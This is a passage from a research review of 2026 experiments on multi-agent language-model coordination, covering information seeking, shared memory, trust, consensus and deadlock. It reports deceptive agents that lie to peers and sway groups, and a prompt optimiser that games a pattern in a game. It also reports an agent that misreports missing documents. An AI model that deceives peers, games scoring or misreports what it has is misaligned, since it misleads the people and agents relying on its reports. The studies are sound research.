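The appendices vary the number of rounds and agents, but not the wording of the prompt. Every baseline score therefore comes from one long prompt, which includes an earnings board and a reminder that agents can falsify the values they send. Rewording the prompt without changing the rules might change o3's score or the order of the models.

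### Whether agents ask in the first place

Yadav and colleagues made it easy for agents to ask for information by listing the pieces each task required and providing a directory that showed who had them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (October 2026) studied tasks that were less clearly laid out, using newer models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Their agents act for different people or organisations, and each has private documents and tools. The largest of their eight families of scenarios covers legal work, in which a lead agent must assemble a document with the help of two to four specialists.

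Some versions of the legal task identified the specialist that held the missing documents, while others left the lead agent to discover that documents were missing. Lead agents generally wrote to the specialists when they were told about the missing documents. When they weren't told, they often contacted nobody, although they could list the other agents and their capabilities at any time. One antitrust agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, when an agent it had never contacted had it.

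Shekkizhar and colleagues describe this as discovery driven by the "phrasing" of the task. But a task that names the holder of a document gives the lead agent new information, so the comparison concerns the prompt's content rather than its wording. It also shows that having a directory is not enough, because an agent has to notice that something is missing before it can ask.

A prompt can instead require agents to ask questions. In one example from *MASBench* (2026), a set of collaboration tests, agents had to ask their partner a question in their first message and could not give a final answer yet. One agent then obtained the award counts it lacked and corrected its answer. This single transcript illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

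Agents also seek information less often when they lose points for doing so. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each of two agents can either answer a question of its own, worth 0.35 points, or take a deduction to look up a danger in its partner's case and post a warning. If both agents look and successfully warn each other, each gets 0.65 points minus the deduction, so the two choices are equally good when the deduction is 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol looked 98.9% of the time when the deduction was 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Fable 5 looked only 55.6% of the time when there was no deduction, since looking still meant giving up the 0.35 points.

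In a second version, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's share of the reward. Fable 5 now looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking would lower its own payoff. A model's willingness to seek information for others can evidently change with the set-up.

Malenfant also used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts to raise the score. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents looked up information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the game, where the dangerous option always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A prompt that raises the group's score may therefore have led the agents to do without one another's information.

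### Reading a partner's notes

An agent can also find a fact without asking anyone. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a store in which they could list the names of entries, read an entry or write one. The prompt described the store as an aid to the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents had half a problem each. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. The answer was 1,326 (34 × 39), but neither agent could see the other's number. The other two agents had arithmetic problems that they could solve alone.

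The researchers tested nine models in October 2026, mostly in 50 runs each. They counted a run as exposed if the list of entries showed an agent something another agent had written. In 213 of 215 exposed runs, an agent then read another agent's entry. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original program, and saw the same behavior in 280 of 286 exposed runs.

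The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote anything down. At least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents that needed each other's results wrote nothing in the Gemini runs and wrote something in only 9 of the 50 Claude Sonnet 5 runs, so nearly all of the 215 exposed runs come from models whose agents wrote readily. To test the other models fairly, Abrahamsson and colleagues put the partner's half into the store before each run started. Both agents then reached the right answer in 48 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and all 50 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

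Agents can read one another's entries and still fail to solve the problem. With GPT-5-nano, agents read one another's entries in 45 of 49 valid runs, but both partners gave the right answer in only 15. The shared store was still essential. When each GPT-6 Astra agent had a private store and otherwise identical prompts, the number of successful runs fell from 49 of 50 to zero, and from 47 to zero in the rebuilt version.

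The prompt told agents to keep working through obstacles and to check their workspace again before submitting, and this second instruction mattered as much as the store did. Without it, the number of GPT-6 Astra runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. Every agent that needed a partner's result looked at the store in its first step, when it was still empty, and the partner typically wrote its result one step later. With the instruction, 99 of these 100 agents looked again after that, while without it none did, and fewer of them wrote down their own results.

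This edit changes the instruction, since it removes an action the agent was supposed to take. It made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5, whose agents rarely left anything to find. For GPT-5.4-mini, it reduced the number of runs with a shared read from 33 to 11 of 50 in the original version, but had no visible effect in the rebuilt one.

### A second wording of the shared-store task

The second researcher had written a new set of prompts to the same specification before seeing the originals. Each agent was still asked to look at the workspace again, but was also told that the other value "is not given in this assignment" and invited to save values under names it chose. The new prompts left out the original explanation that the store saves an agent from repeating intermediate work. The problems changed from sums of digits to products of two-digit numbers. These changes went beyond paraphrase,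 though the agents' situation and goal stayed the same.

Agents shared much less under the new prompts. There was a shared read in 41 of 50 runs for GPT-6 Astra, 17 of 50 for GPT-5-nano, 2 of 33 for GPT-5.4 and none of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had shared in all 40 of its valid runs in the original experiment, had no valid runs with the new prompts.

Abrahamsson and colleagues warn that two of these drops do not isolate the effect of wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before its command, and the new program accepted only replies that contained the command alone. The original program would have accepted 308 of the 309 replies that the new one rejected. With GPT-5-nano, most of the remaining sharing was accidental. Its agents chose generic names such as "calc" and "temp", overwrote one another's entries and then read back what they took to be their own. Only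 2 of the 17 runs include an agent reading an entry under a name it had not itself written to, and no run succeeded.

They add that the second researcher's program had run the four OpenAI models at a lower reasoning effort than planned, which could also explain the models' drops. Another of their results largely removes that doubt for GPT-6 Astra. The second researcher later ran the original prompts through the same program, at first with the same low effort. In those low-effort runs, Astra agents read one another's entries and both partners were right in all 50 runs, compared with only 13 runs in which both were right under the new prompts. No run was lost to invalid replies in either set, so the main remaining differences are the new text and the new arithmetic problems. GPT-5.4-mini also dropped at equal effort. Its agents read one another's entries in 23 of 50 runs with the original prompts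 and in none with the new ones, although badly formatted replies cut short many of the runs with the original prompts.

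## Whether agents believe what other agents tell them

Agents can ignore true information and adopt false information from other agents. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected 3,211 discussions among open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters that had ended in a wrong answer, and used language models to label what went wrong. They found a failure to recover from a mistake, such as ignoring another agent's correction, in 94.9% of the discussions, and a consensus failure, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. The labelling started from the fact that these discussions had failed, which may have inflated both figures. But reasoning errors were equally common in failed discussions and in a sample of 500 successful ones (35% in both), so how the agents handled their mistakes mattered more.

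Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed. Letting them retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that draw on several documents.

Besides assigning roles, a prompt can describe the sender of a message or how two agents are related, or ask for a certain tone. Most experiments on these use debates, in which all the agents see the same question and exchange answers and arguments. These experiments therefore measure whether an agent accepts a peer's argument, which is not quite the same as believing a fact that only the peer holds.

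### Labels on the sender

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same text has more influence under one author's name than under another's. They used the open models Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Three copies of one model answered a question, then each read the others' responses alongside its own. When a peer disagreed with the copy reading its response, the researchers swapped the two responses without changing their wording, so that the peer's response was labelled as the reader's own latest opinion and the reader's response was labelled as the peer's. They also varied where the responses appeared in the prompt, to separate the effect of the label from that of position.

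They then made the receiver answer at once and read off the probabilities. If $X$ is the receiver's previous answer and $Y$ the peer's, the adoption margin is

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

Increasing $m$ by 1 multiplies the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 2.7. The first two columns of the table show the results of the swap and the move. The last two show the results of a related test, in which a short note described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this".

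| Model | Peer's text labelled as the receiver's own | Same text in another position | Strong instead of poor record | Professor instead of ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.749 | −0.019 | +0.560 | +0.077 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.086 | +0.024 | +0.876 | +0.011 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.302 | −0.032 | +1.905 | +0.793 |

The label mattered about 40 times as much as the position. Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma. A shift of this size need not change the receiver's choice. If a receiver favoured its own answer by 4 to 1 before the swap, it would still favour it by 1.9 to 1 with Qwen and about 1.1 to 1 with Gemma. The swap also changes two labels at once, so part of the effect may come from the receiver's earlier text no longer being labelled as its own.

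Each of these edits gives the receiver different information about the author, so none is a paraphrase. Some of the reactions are sensible. A source with a strong record deserves more weight, and in all three models a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The preference for text labelled as the receiver's own is harder to defend. All the agents were copies of one model, so the receiver's response was on average no more likely to be right than a peer's.

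The prompt also gave no evidence for the track records. An agent that calls itself reliable could gain influence the same way, which may be how the phrase "reliable source" helped wrong numbers persist in the 2024 GPT-4 guessing game.

The message still affected Qwen more than its label did. Qwen is the model for which Batra and colleagues report the full breakdown. A peer's reasoning without its answer moved the margin by 1.31, while the bare answer moved it by 0.59. When Qwen agents changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% of the new answers were already the most probable choice before the agent had written any reasoning, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. Many of the reasons in a debate transcript may therefore have come after the decision, which makes it hard to tell from the transcript what convinced an agent.

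### Stated relations and a strict test of wording

Shen, Shang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that reword a group's system prompts while keeping the instruction the same. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they added text that scored every pair of agents from −1 to 1. Depending on the version, the score represented attitude (how favourably the agents regard each other), trust (how much credibility they give each other's statements) or influence (how they respond to each other's opinions and proposals).

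In each of two teams, three agents independently answered a multiple-choice question, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's responses. One team was Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mixtral 8x22B, and the other was three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

The main measure was the consensus rate, the share of initially disputed questions that ended in unanimity. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, raising every influence score from −1 to 1 increased the open-weight team's consensus rate from 33.8% to 76.9%, but the share of those agreements that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Agents instructed to follow one another therefore agreed more often on both right and wrong answers, with correct consensus rising from 22.6% to 44.9% of all disputed questions and wrong consensus from 11.2% to 32.0%.

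Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the first 100 questions with two more versions of the text. The paraphrase replaced terms such as "influence score" and "follow their lead" with a description of moving towards or away from another agent's recommendations. The reordered version kept the original sentences but listed the pairs of agents in reverse order. Every version had 82 words in the definition and 45 in the statements about the pairs.

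| Version of the prompt | Consensus with all scores at −1 | Consensus with all scores at 1 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0% | 73.9% | 31.9 |
| Paraphrased | 30.8% | 70.4% | 39.6 |
| Reordered | 33.3% | 76.6% | 43.3 |

Each row shows the effect of changing the instruction, and each column shows the effect of changing only its wording or order. Changing the instruction moved the consensus rate by at least 32 points, while changing the wording or order moved it by at most 11 points when the scores were negative and 6 when they were positive. For this team, the smallest effect of changing the instruction was roughly three times the largest effect of changing its wording or order.

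The 11 points may overstate the effect of wording. With the original text and negative scores, the consensus rate was 42.0% on these 100 questions and 33.8% on all 1,000, so a sample of this size can be 8 points off. The prompt also affected the agents' first answers, so the three versions produced different sets of disputed questions. On the other hand, the test tried only one paraphrase and one reordering, and another wording might do worse. The test also covered only influence scores and one team, and it measured whether the agents agreed, not whether the agreed answers were right.

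Mentioning relations between agents in the prompt also affected the results, even when the description gave an agent no reason to trust or distrust anyone. On the two sets of factual questions, a block that described every relation as neutral lowered both consensus and accuracy in all 12 comparisons with a prompt that left relations out. Describing every relation as positive lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons.

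### Asking for agreement or for a fight

Tone has a large effect on what agents write to one another. For *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), Qian had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions on social and political issues. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Before each reply, the agent received a friendly instruction (seek common ground and concede when the other side has a point), a hostile one (stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason), or none. After the reply, it rated its agreement with the peer's message and restated its answer to the survey question.

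Across the groups, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 9.5% to 19.3% under the hostile one. With no instruction, the range was 64.7% to 92.4%, so the agents were agreeable by default. A judge model that saw the replies but not the agents' ratings mostly confirmed those ratings.

In the two-agent debates, agents switched to another option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Qian does not report this rate by tone, so tone may have affected it. But each tone covered about a third of the turns, so even if every switch had happened under one tone, the rate under that tone would be about 16% at most, much smaller than the gap of 61 to 82 points in reported agreement.

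Another test supports this reading. Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The recipients then disagreed in 76.0% of their replies, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but they switched options only slightly more often (7.7% compared with 6.4%).

One reason for the low rates is that the agents had nothing new to tell each other. They had all read the same question and mostly agreed from the start. In a hidden profile, by contrast, a peer's message can contain a fact that should change the answer, and Qian's results don't show how tone would affect whether agents use that fact. Each tone also had only one wording, and both instructions asked for different conduct as well as a different manner.

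Agents revised their answers far more readily in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Pairs of models chosen from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum and had up to four rounds to agree. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 33.9% of the disputes. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of all disputes (about five in six of the initial disagreements) and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%.

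Sachdeva and van Nuenen also edited the system prompt. Its section on goals made the correct verdict the first priority and discouraged agents from changing their minds only to reach consensus. Deleting that section did not affect how often agents changed their verdicts. Replacing it with one that gave consensus and correctness equal weight made all three models revise more often, GPT-4.1 most of all. A version that prioritized persuading the opponent made them revise less often.

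The paper's text states that consensus did not rise when the two goals had equal weight, but its table shows that consensus rose for two of the three model pairs. The share of disputes without consensus fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT-4.1, while it rose from 11.5% to 12.9% for Claude and Gemini.

So a prompt can change what agents conclude as well as how they talk. The equal-weight version gave agents a new goal for the verdict, whereas Qian's instructions concerned how to engage with a message. This difference may explain much of the contrast, though the older models and the contested questions probably contributed too.

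The order in which the agents answered also strongly affected how often they agreed. When both answered at the same time, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on 66.1% of disputes. They agreed on nearly 90% when GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before giving its own, and on about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. GPT-4.1 tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but to adopt Claude's if it read that first.

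Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested how agreeableness affects accuracy in debates between Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from insisting on independent reasoning to keeping harmony even if accuracy suffered, and tried every combination. The best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points of accuracy. The worst usually paired two very agreeable agents, while the best often mixed an agreeable agent with a contrary one, although in one set of debates two contrary agents did best. Similarly, a single dissenter helped GPT-4.1 groups in HiddenBench more than two or three did. Some of the 5.9-point difference will be luck, because the best and worst were picked from 64 pairs of prompts.

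### Sources that lie

Believing other agents too readily is harmful when one of them lies. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by giving an agent ten to fifteen decisions to make, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. The agent had to rely on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nothing in the prompt suggested that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, each lie would eventually contradict an honest report, so an attentive agent could work out which scout to ignore.

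Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time, no matter how often the scout lied. The accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62% as the scout lied more often. A one-sentence warning in the prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Anthropic compared models without varying the prompt.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which a warning was not enough. Five agents had to work out where an object had ended up, and each had seen only some of its moves. The instructions warned every agent that at most one participant might be unreliable. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. Hannah reports it in the honest version, but in the deceptive version she adds an invented move back to the bottle and sticks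 to her account through three rounds of discussion.

The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with 120 stories each. The table shows what the other four agents concluded.

| Final outcome | Everyone honest | One agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |

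The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates how badly the agents did. Yan and colleagues built the deceptive stories so that exactly two accounts fitted the evidence, one in which Hannah was unreliable and one in which Lucas was. An ideal reasoner would therefore have answered "unknown", which the agents were allowed to do. The agents were wrong to settle on the lie, which they did in 43.3% of the runs.

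The honest witness's testimony reached the remaining agents, who referred to it about as often as to the liar's. But by the end, 70.7% of their messages sided with the liar and 25.4% with the witness. The liar's story had an advantage because one or two honest agents had last seen the object in the false location and so appeared to confirm it. Even a single false statement misled the group in many stories. With GPT-5.5, when the key witness gave no testimony and left before the discussion, the others still found the truth in 93 of 120 stories. When the witness left after one false statement, the honest agents kept repeating it, and they found the truth in about 37.

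### Why a single instruction cannot fix both errors

An operator who reads these results might instruct agents to be sceptical. After reading about hidden profiles, the same operator might tell them to take a claim seriously even if only one agent makes it. Anthropic points out that these instructions work against each other, because increasing trust to fix one failure makes the other worse.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose 100 reports each come from one agent and go against what the rest of the group thinks, and that 60 are true and 40 false. If an agent accepts any such report with probability $t$, the expected number of errors is

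$$60(1-t) + 40t.$$

At $t = 0.8$, the agent rejects 12 true reports and accepts 32 false ones. If an instruction to be more sceptical lowers $t$ to 0.3, the agent accepts only 12 false reports but rejects 42 true ones. An agent that accepted 80% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones would make only 12 errors of each kind. It would have to distinguish true reports from false ones, and a general instruction to trust or doubt doesn't help it do that.

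Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added three observers who had witnessed nothing themselves. The observers rarely endorsed either side's testimony. When they joined the discussion, majorities for the false location across the whole group fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also fell.

Accurate track records would help an agent decide which sources to believe, since all three models that Batra and colleagues tested gave more weight to a source with a good one. A more specific instruction would also help. The lies in Anthropic's scout test eventually contradict what other scouts have observed, whereas the decisive fact in a hidden profile contradicts only what the others prefer. An agent told to doubt reports that conflict with several independent observations, and to accept those that conflict only with the group's opinion, could in principle do well on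 both. It would still have trouble with Hannah. Lucas saw the turnip reach the pantry, but it could have been moved later, so the agent would have to answer "unknown" or find another witness.

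## Reaching agreement and acting together

Even when every agent has all the facts and none of them is lying, the group can still fail to settle on one answer or on who does what, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others are about to do. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can see each other clearly and still step to the same side. Several recent experiments isolate this difficulty in small games. In some of them, adding a few sentences to the prompt turns almost constant failure into almost constant success.

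### Settling on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number with a short public explanation, reads the other proposals, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

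A group reaches valid agreement if it votes to stop while all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with that number. If it votes to stop without meeting these conditions, the agreement is invalid. If 50 rounds pass without enough votes, the result is a timeout.

A simple program would solve this in two rounds by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first. The agents have the same information as the program, but no shared rule for using it. Their prompt suggests looking at what most agents are proposing, which is little help at the start because, with four agents and 51 possible numbers, about 89% of games begin with four different proposals.

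Of 600 runs without saboteurs, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Groups that failed usually timed out and seldom agreed on something wrong.

One version of the prompt included the warning that the network "MAY contain Byzantine agents trying to prevent agreement" (in computer science, "Byzantine" means possibly faulty or malicious). With this warning, the 14B groups reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs. With the other version, they reached it in 75.4% and took about half as long. The paper's figures for runs per setting and in total imply that each percentage is based on either 75 or 150 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 30 comparisons with 75 runs, and about once in 400 with 150.

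Berdoz and colleagues infer that mentioning possible saboteurs slows agreement even when there are none. Their main text says the second prompt leaves saboteurs out, but the version in their appendix states that there are "NO Byzantine (malicious) agents", that everyone is honest and cooperative, and that the agent should "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and either could have produced the 16-point gap.

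The two prompts differ in other ways as well:

- The warned agents play a "Byzantine Consensus Game" and the reassured ones a "Cooperative Consensus Game".
- The warned agents lose if the game stops while honest agents hold different numbers. For the reassured agents, the only listed way to lose is to miss the deadline.
- The warned agents should vote to stop once all the *honest* agents seem to agree, although they can't tell who is honest. The reassured agents should do so once all agents agree.

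The last two differences could cause timeouts directly. Even if every agent proposes 17 from the tenth round onwards, the group still times out if too few agents vote to stop, and a warned agent has more reason to withhold its vote. The prompt may therefore have affected the voting more than the agents' ability to converge on a number.

A cleaner comparison would keep the game's name, goals, loss conditions and voting rules identical, and vary only one sentence about saboteurs. One group of agents would not see the sentence, a second would read that there may be saboteurs, and a third would read that there are none. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of mentioning possible saboteurs. Testing several paraphrases of the warning would show whether its phrasing matters. The warning would still give the agents new information, and some caution is a sensible response to it.

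Voting can't explain every failure of this kind, at least in weak models. In a variant by Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, there was no vote. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and 15 agents succeeded if they all held the same number at the end. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and their prompt also warned of saboteurs. With none present, they failed in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the settings, although each setting had only ten runs. (Software that discarded extreme proposals before the agents saw them restored agreement in nearly every run.)

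### Five agents and five forks

Agents can agree on a number by all doing the same thing, but sharing resources often requires them to act differently from one another. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers, a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both of the forks beside it to eat, and puts both down after a meal. On each turn, all five simultaneously choose to pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, release what they hold, or wait.

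If all five agents pick up their left fork, each waits for a fork that its neighbour holds. This is a deadlock, in which each participant waits for something that another will not release until it gets what it needs. Two software agents can deadlock in the same way if both need to edit the same two files and each locks one of them.

The benchmark counts a game as deadlocked if, at the end of any turn, all the forks are taken and no agent has two. This is strict, since an agent could still put its fork down on the next turn. A game also counts as deadlocked if any agent still hasn't eaten enough after 30 turns.

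Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, played under five system prompts without exchanging messages. The 95% interval in the table is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Prompt | What it contains | Games | Deadlocked | 95% interval | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rules and actions only | 20 | 100% | 83.9–100 | 0 |
| Default | Rules, plus goals such as avoiding deadlock | 30 | 90% | 74.4–96.5 | 0.15 |
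| Theory of mind | Default, plus advice to predict the neighbours' actions | 20 | 5% | 0.9–23.6 | 0.59 |
| Symmetry-breaking | Default, plus advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1 | 0.28 |
| Resource ordering | Rules, plus a fixed order for picking up forks | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1 | 0.73 |

Players that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of 30 games (interval 5.3–29.7). Gemini did much worse than chance under the default prompt because its five agents were copies of one model in identical positions, so they tended to reason alike and reach for the fork on the same side at the same time. If each agent picked one of the four actions at random, all five would pick up the left fork on the same turn about once in 1,000 turns. Random players can still reach a deadlock over several turns, but they seldom do so in a single turn.

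Other experiments also find that copies of the same model have trouble acting differently from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people to name something, such as a city, without communicating. When rewarded for matching their partner, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

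The link between the two results is simple. If both players choose independently, and each gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, they match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

A model that names one city 85% of the time, and spreads its other answers over many cities, will match its copy about 72% of the time ($0.85^2$). The same habit makes it harder for the two to give different answers when they need to. Raising the temperature made copies better at differing and worse at matching, as the formula predicts.

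### Why the fork rule works

The resource-ordering prompt numbers the agents from 0 to 4 and tells the even-numbered ones to pick up their right fork first and the odd-numbered ones their left, so they don't have to rely on luck.

This rule prevents the deadlock, in which each of the five agents holds exactly one fork. In that deadlock, if one agent holds its left fork, the neighbour on that side lacks its right fork, because they are the same fork, so the neighbour must hold its own left fork. Repeating the argument around the table shows that all five hold their left forks. Likewise, if any agent holds its right fork, they all do. But under the rule, an even-numbered agent with one fork always holds the right one and an odd-numbered agent always holds the left one, so the five cannot all hold forks on the same side.

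Gemini's agents seem to have followed the rule exactly. All 20 games produced meals at the same rate, equivalent to 22 in 30 turns.

The other two successful prompts give every agent the same advice and no distinct role. If all five agents followed that advice identically, they would all wait and then reach for a fork at the same time. The advice works because the model's output is partly random, so some agents wait while others act. Waiting also takes time, which is probably why the symmetry-breaking prompt produced fewer than half as many meals as the fixed order.

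These are all changes to the instructions. "Always grab your RIGHT fork first" gives the agent a solution that computer scientists worked out decades ago and that the default prompt doesn't contain. The drop from 90% to 0% therefore shows that Gemini can follow a good rule, but that five copies rarely arrive at one independently. Hasan and BusiReddyGari interpret it similarly, as evidence that designers can put coordination rules in the prompt and expect agents to follow them.

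The experiment did not test the same rule in several wordings, so it does not measure sensitivity to phrasing. The closest pair is the minimal and default prompts, which differ in whether they state any goals. Chance could explain the difference between their rates of 100% and 90%.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari go further and conclude that the rules around the model, rather than its ability, determine whether a group deadlocks, but their own results under the default prompt don't fully support this. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70% and Llama 4 Maverick in 77%. With 20 or 30 games each, many of these rates overlap statistically, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is too large to be luck. They also tested the alternative prompts only on Gemini, the model with the most room to improve.

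### Messages before acting

Agents can also break a tie by exchanging messages. Gemini deadlocked in 90% of games with no messages and 86.7% (26 of 30) with one round of messages per turn. The rate was 0% (of 20 games) with three rounds and 5% (1 of 20) with five. One round didn't help Llama 4 Maverick either. Its deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, though the rise could be chance.

In a single exchange, every agent announces a plan before reading anyone else's. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, they learn about the conflict but can't agree on who should give way. A second round lets some of them change their plans, and a third lets the others see the change. After three rounds, Gemini's agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, so their messages were a fairly good guide to their actions.

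These conditions may differ in more than the number of rounds. Going by the prompts in the paper's appendix, agents in the one-round version wrote their message and chose their action in the same reply, so a message would have reached the neighbours too late to affect that turn. The three-round version used a separate discussion prompt that asked each agent what it intended to do and what it would like its neighbours to do. That request may have helped by itself. A fair test would give the one-round agents the same discussion prompt once, before they act.

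Giving agents more memory did not make up for a lack of discussion. When Gemini's agents could not exchange messages, they deadlocked in 85% of games if they could see the last three turns and 90% if they could see the last five. Copies of the same model are still likely to react similarly to similar histories. Letting the agents act one after another, so that each saw the previous agent's move, eliminated Gemini's deadlocks without any change to the strategy in the prompt.

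### A partner described as a copy

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that telling agents they are copies of one another can backfire, although it might be expected to help them plan around behaving alike. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without having agreed on any conventions.

In their main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A wall separates them. Alice can do one of four things:

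- end the game, for a joint reward of 1 point
- remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a cost of 5 points
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, also for free

If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob either guesses, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, which earns half a point. Removing the wall is safe and gives $10 - 5 = 5$ points. Using the light could give the full 10, but only if both players have the same idea of whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it with probability $p$, the expected reward is

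$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

This exceeds 5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. Without an agreed code, nothing justifies that much confidence. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the light should mean cat, while GPT-5.2 called it a "natural convention" that the light meant dog.

Hayler and colleagues then added two sentences to the prompt stating that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself" and ran on the same model. They asked each model for its move 100 times from the same position. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without these sentences. With them, it did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall over 95% of the time. With the added sentences, this fell to about half when they saw a dog. As Bob, both also guessed more often when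 they should have declined.

Bob cannot use the light to tell the two animals apart if it comes on for both. Even if he always made the best choice, GPT-5.2's new behaviour could earn an average of only about 0.7 points ($0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 0.5$), compared with 3.9 at its original rate of removing the wall.

Hayler and colleagues' explanation is that the models act as if they had a fixed idea of the natural code, which any copy would share. For some models this would be a good reason to use the light. Gemini 3 Pro consistently treats "on" as meaning cat, and it coordinates well with itself. GPT-5.2 is not consistent in this way. As Alice, it behaves as if it made up the code after seeing the animal, so that "on" seems the natural signal for whichever animal it has seen.

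The two added sentences give the agent new information about its partner, so they are not a paraphrase. Two other changes in the same experiment come much closer to one. The first replaced the on and off signals with red and blue lights, and the second put the whole description in German. Neither change affects the rewards. With the coloured lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Qwen also ended the game for 1 point more often with the coloured lights, and more often still in German. Switching to colours does remove a possible cue, since "off" is also what happens if Alice does nothing, but translating the description removes no such cue.

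Newer models do not reliably play better. Without the added sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% with little reasoning to 74% with a lot, and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%.

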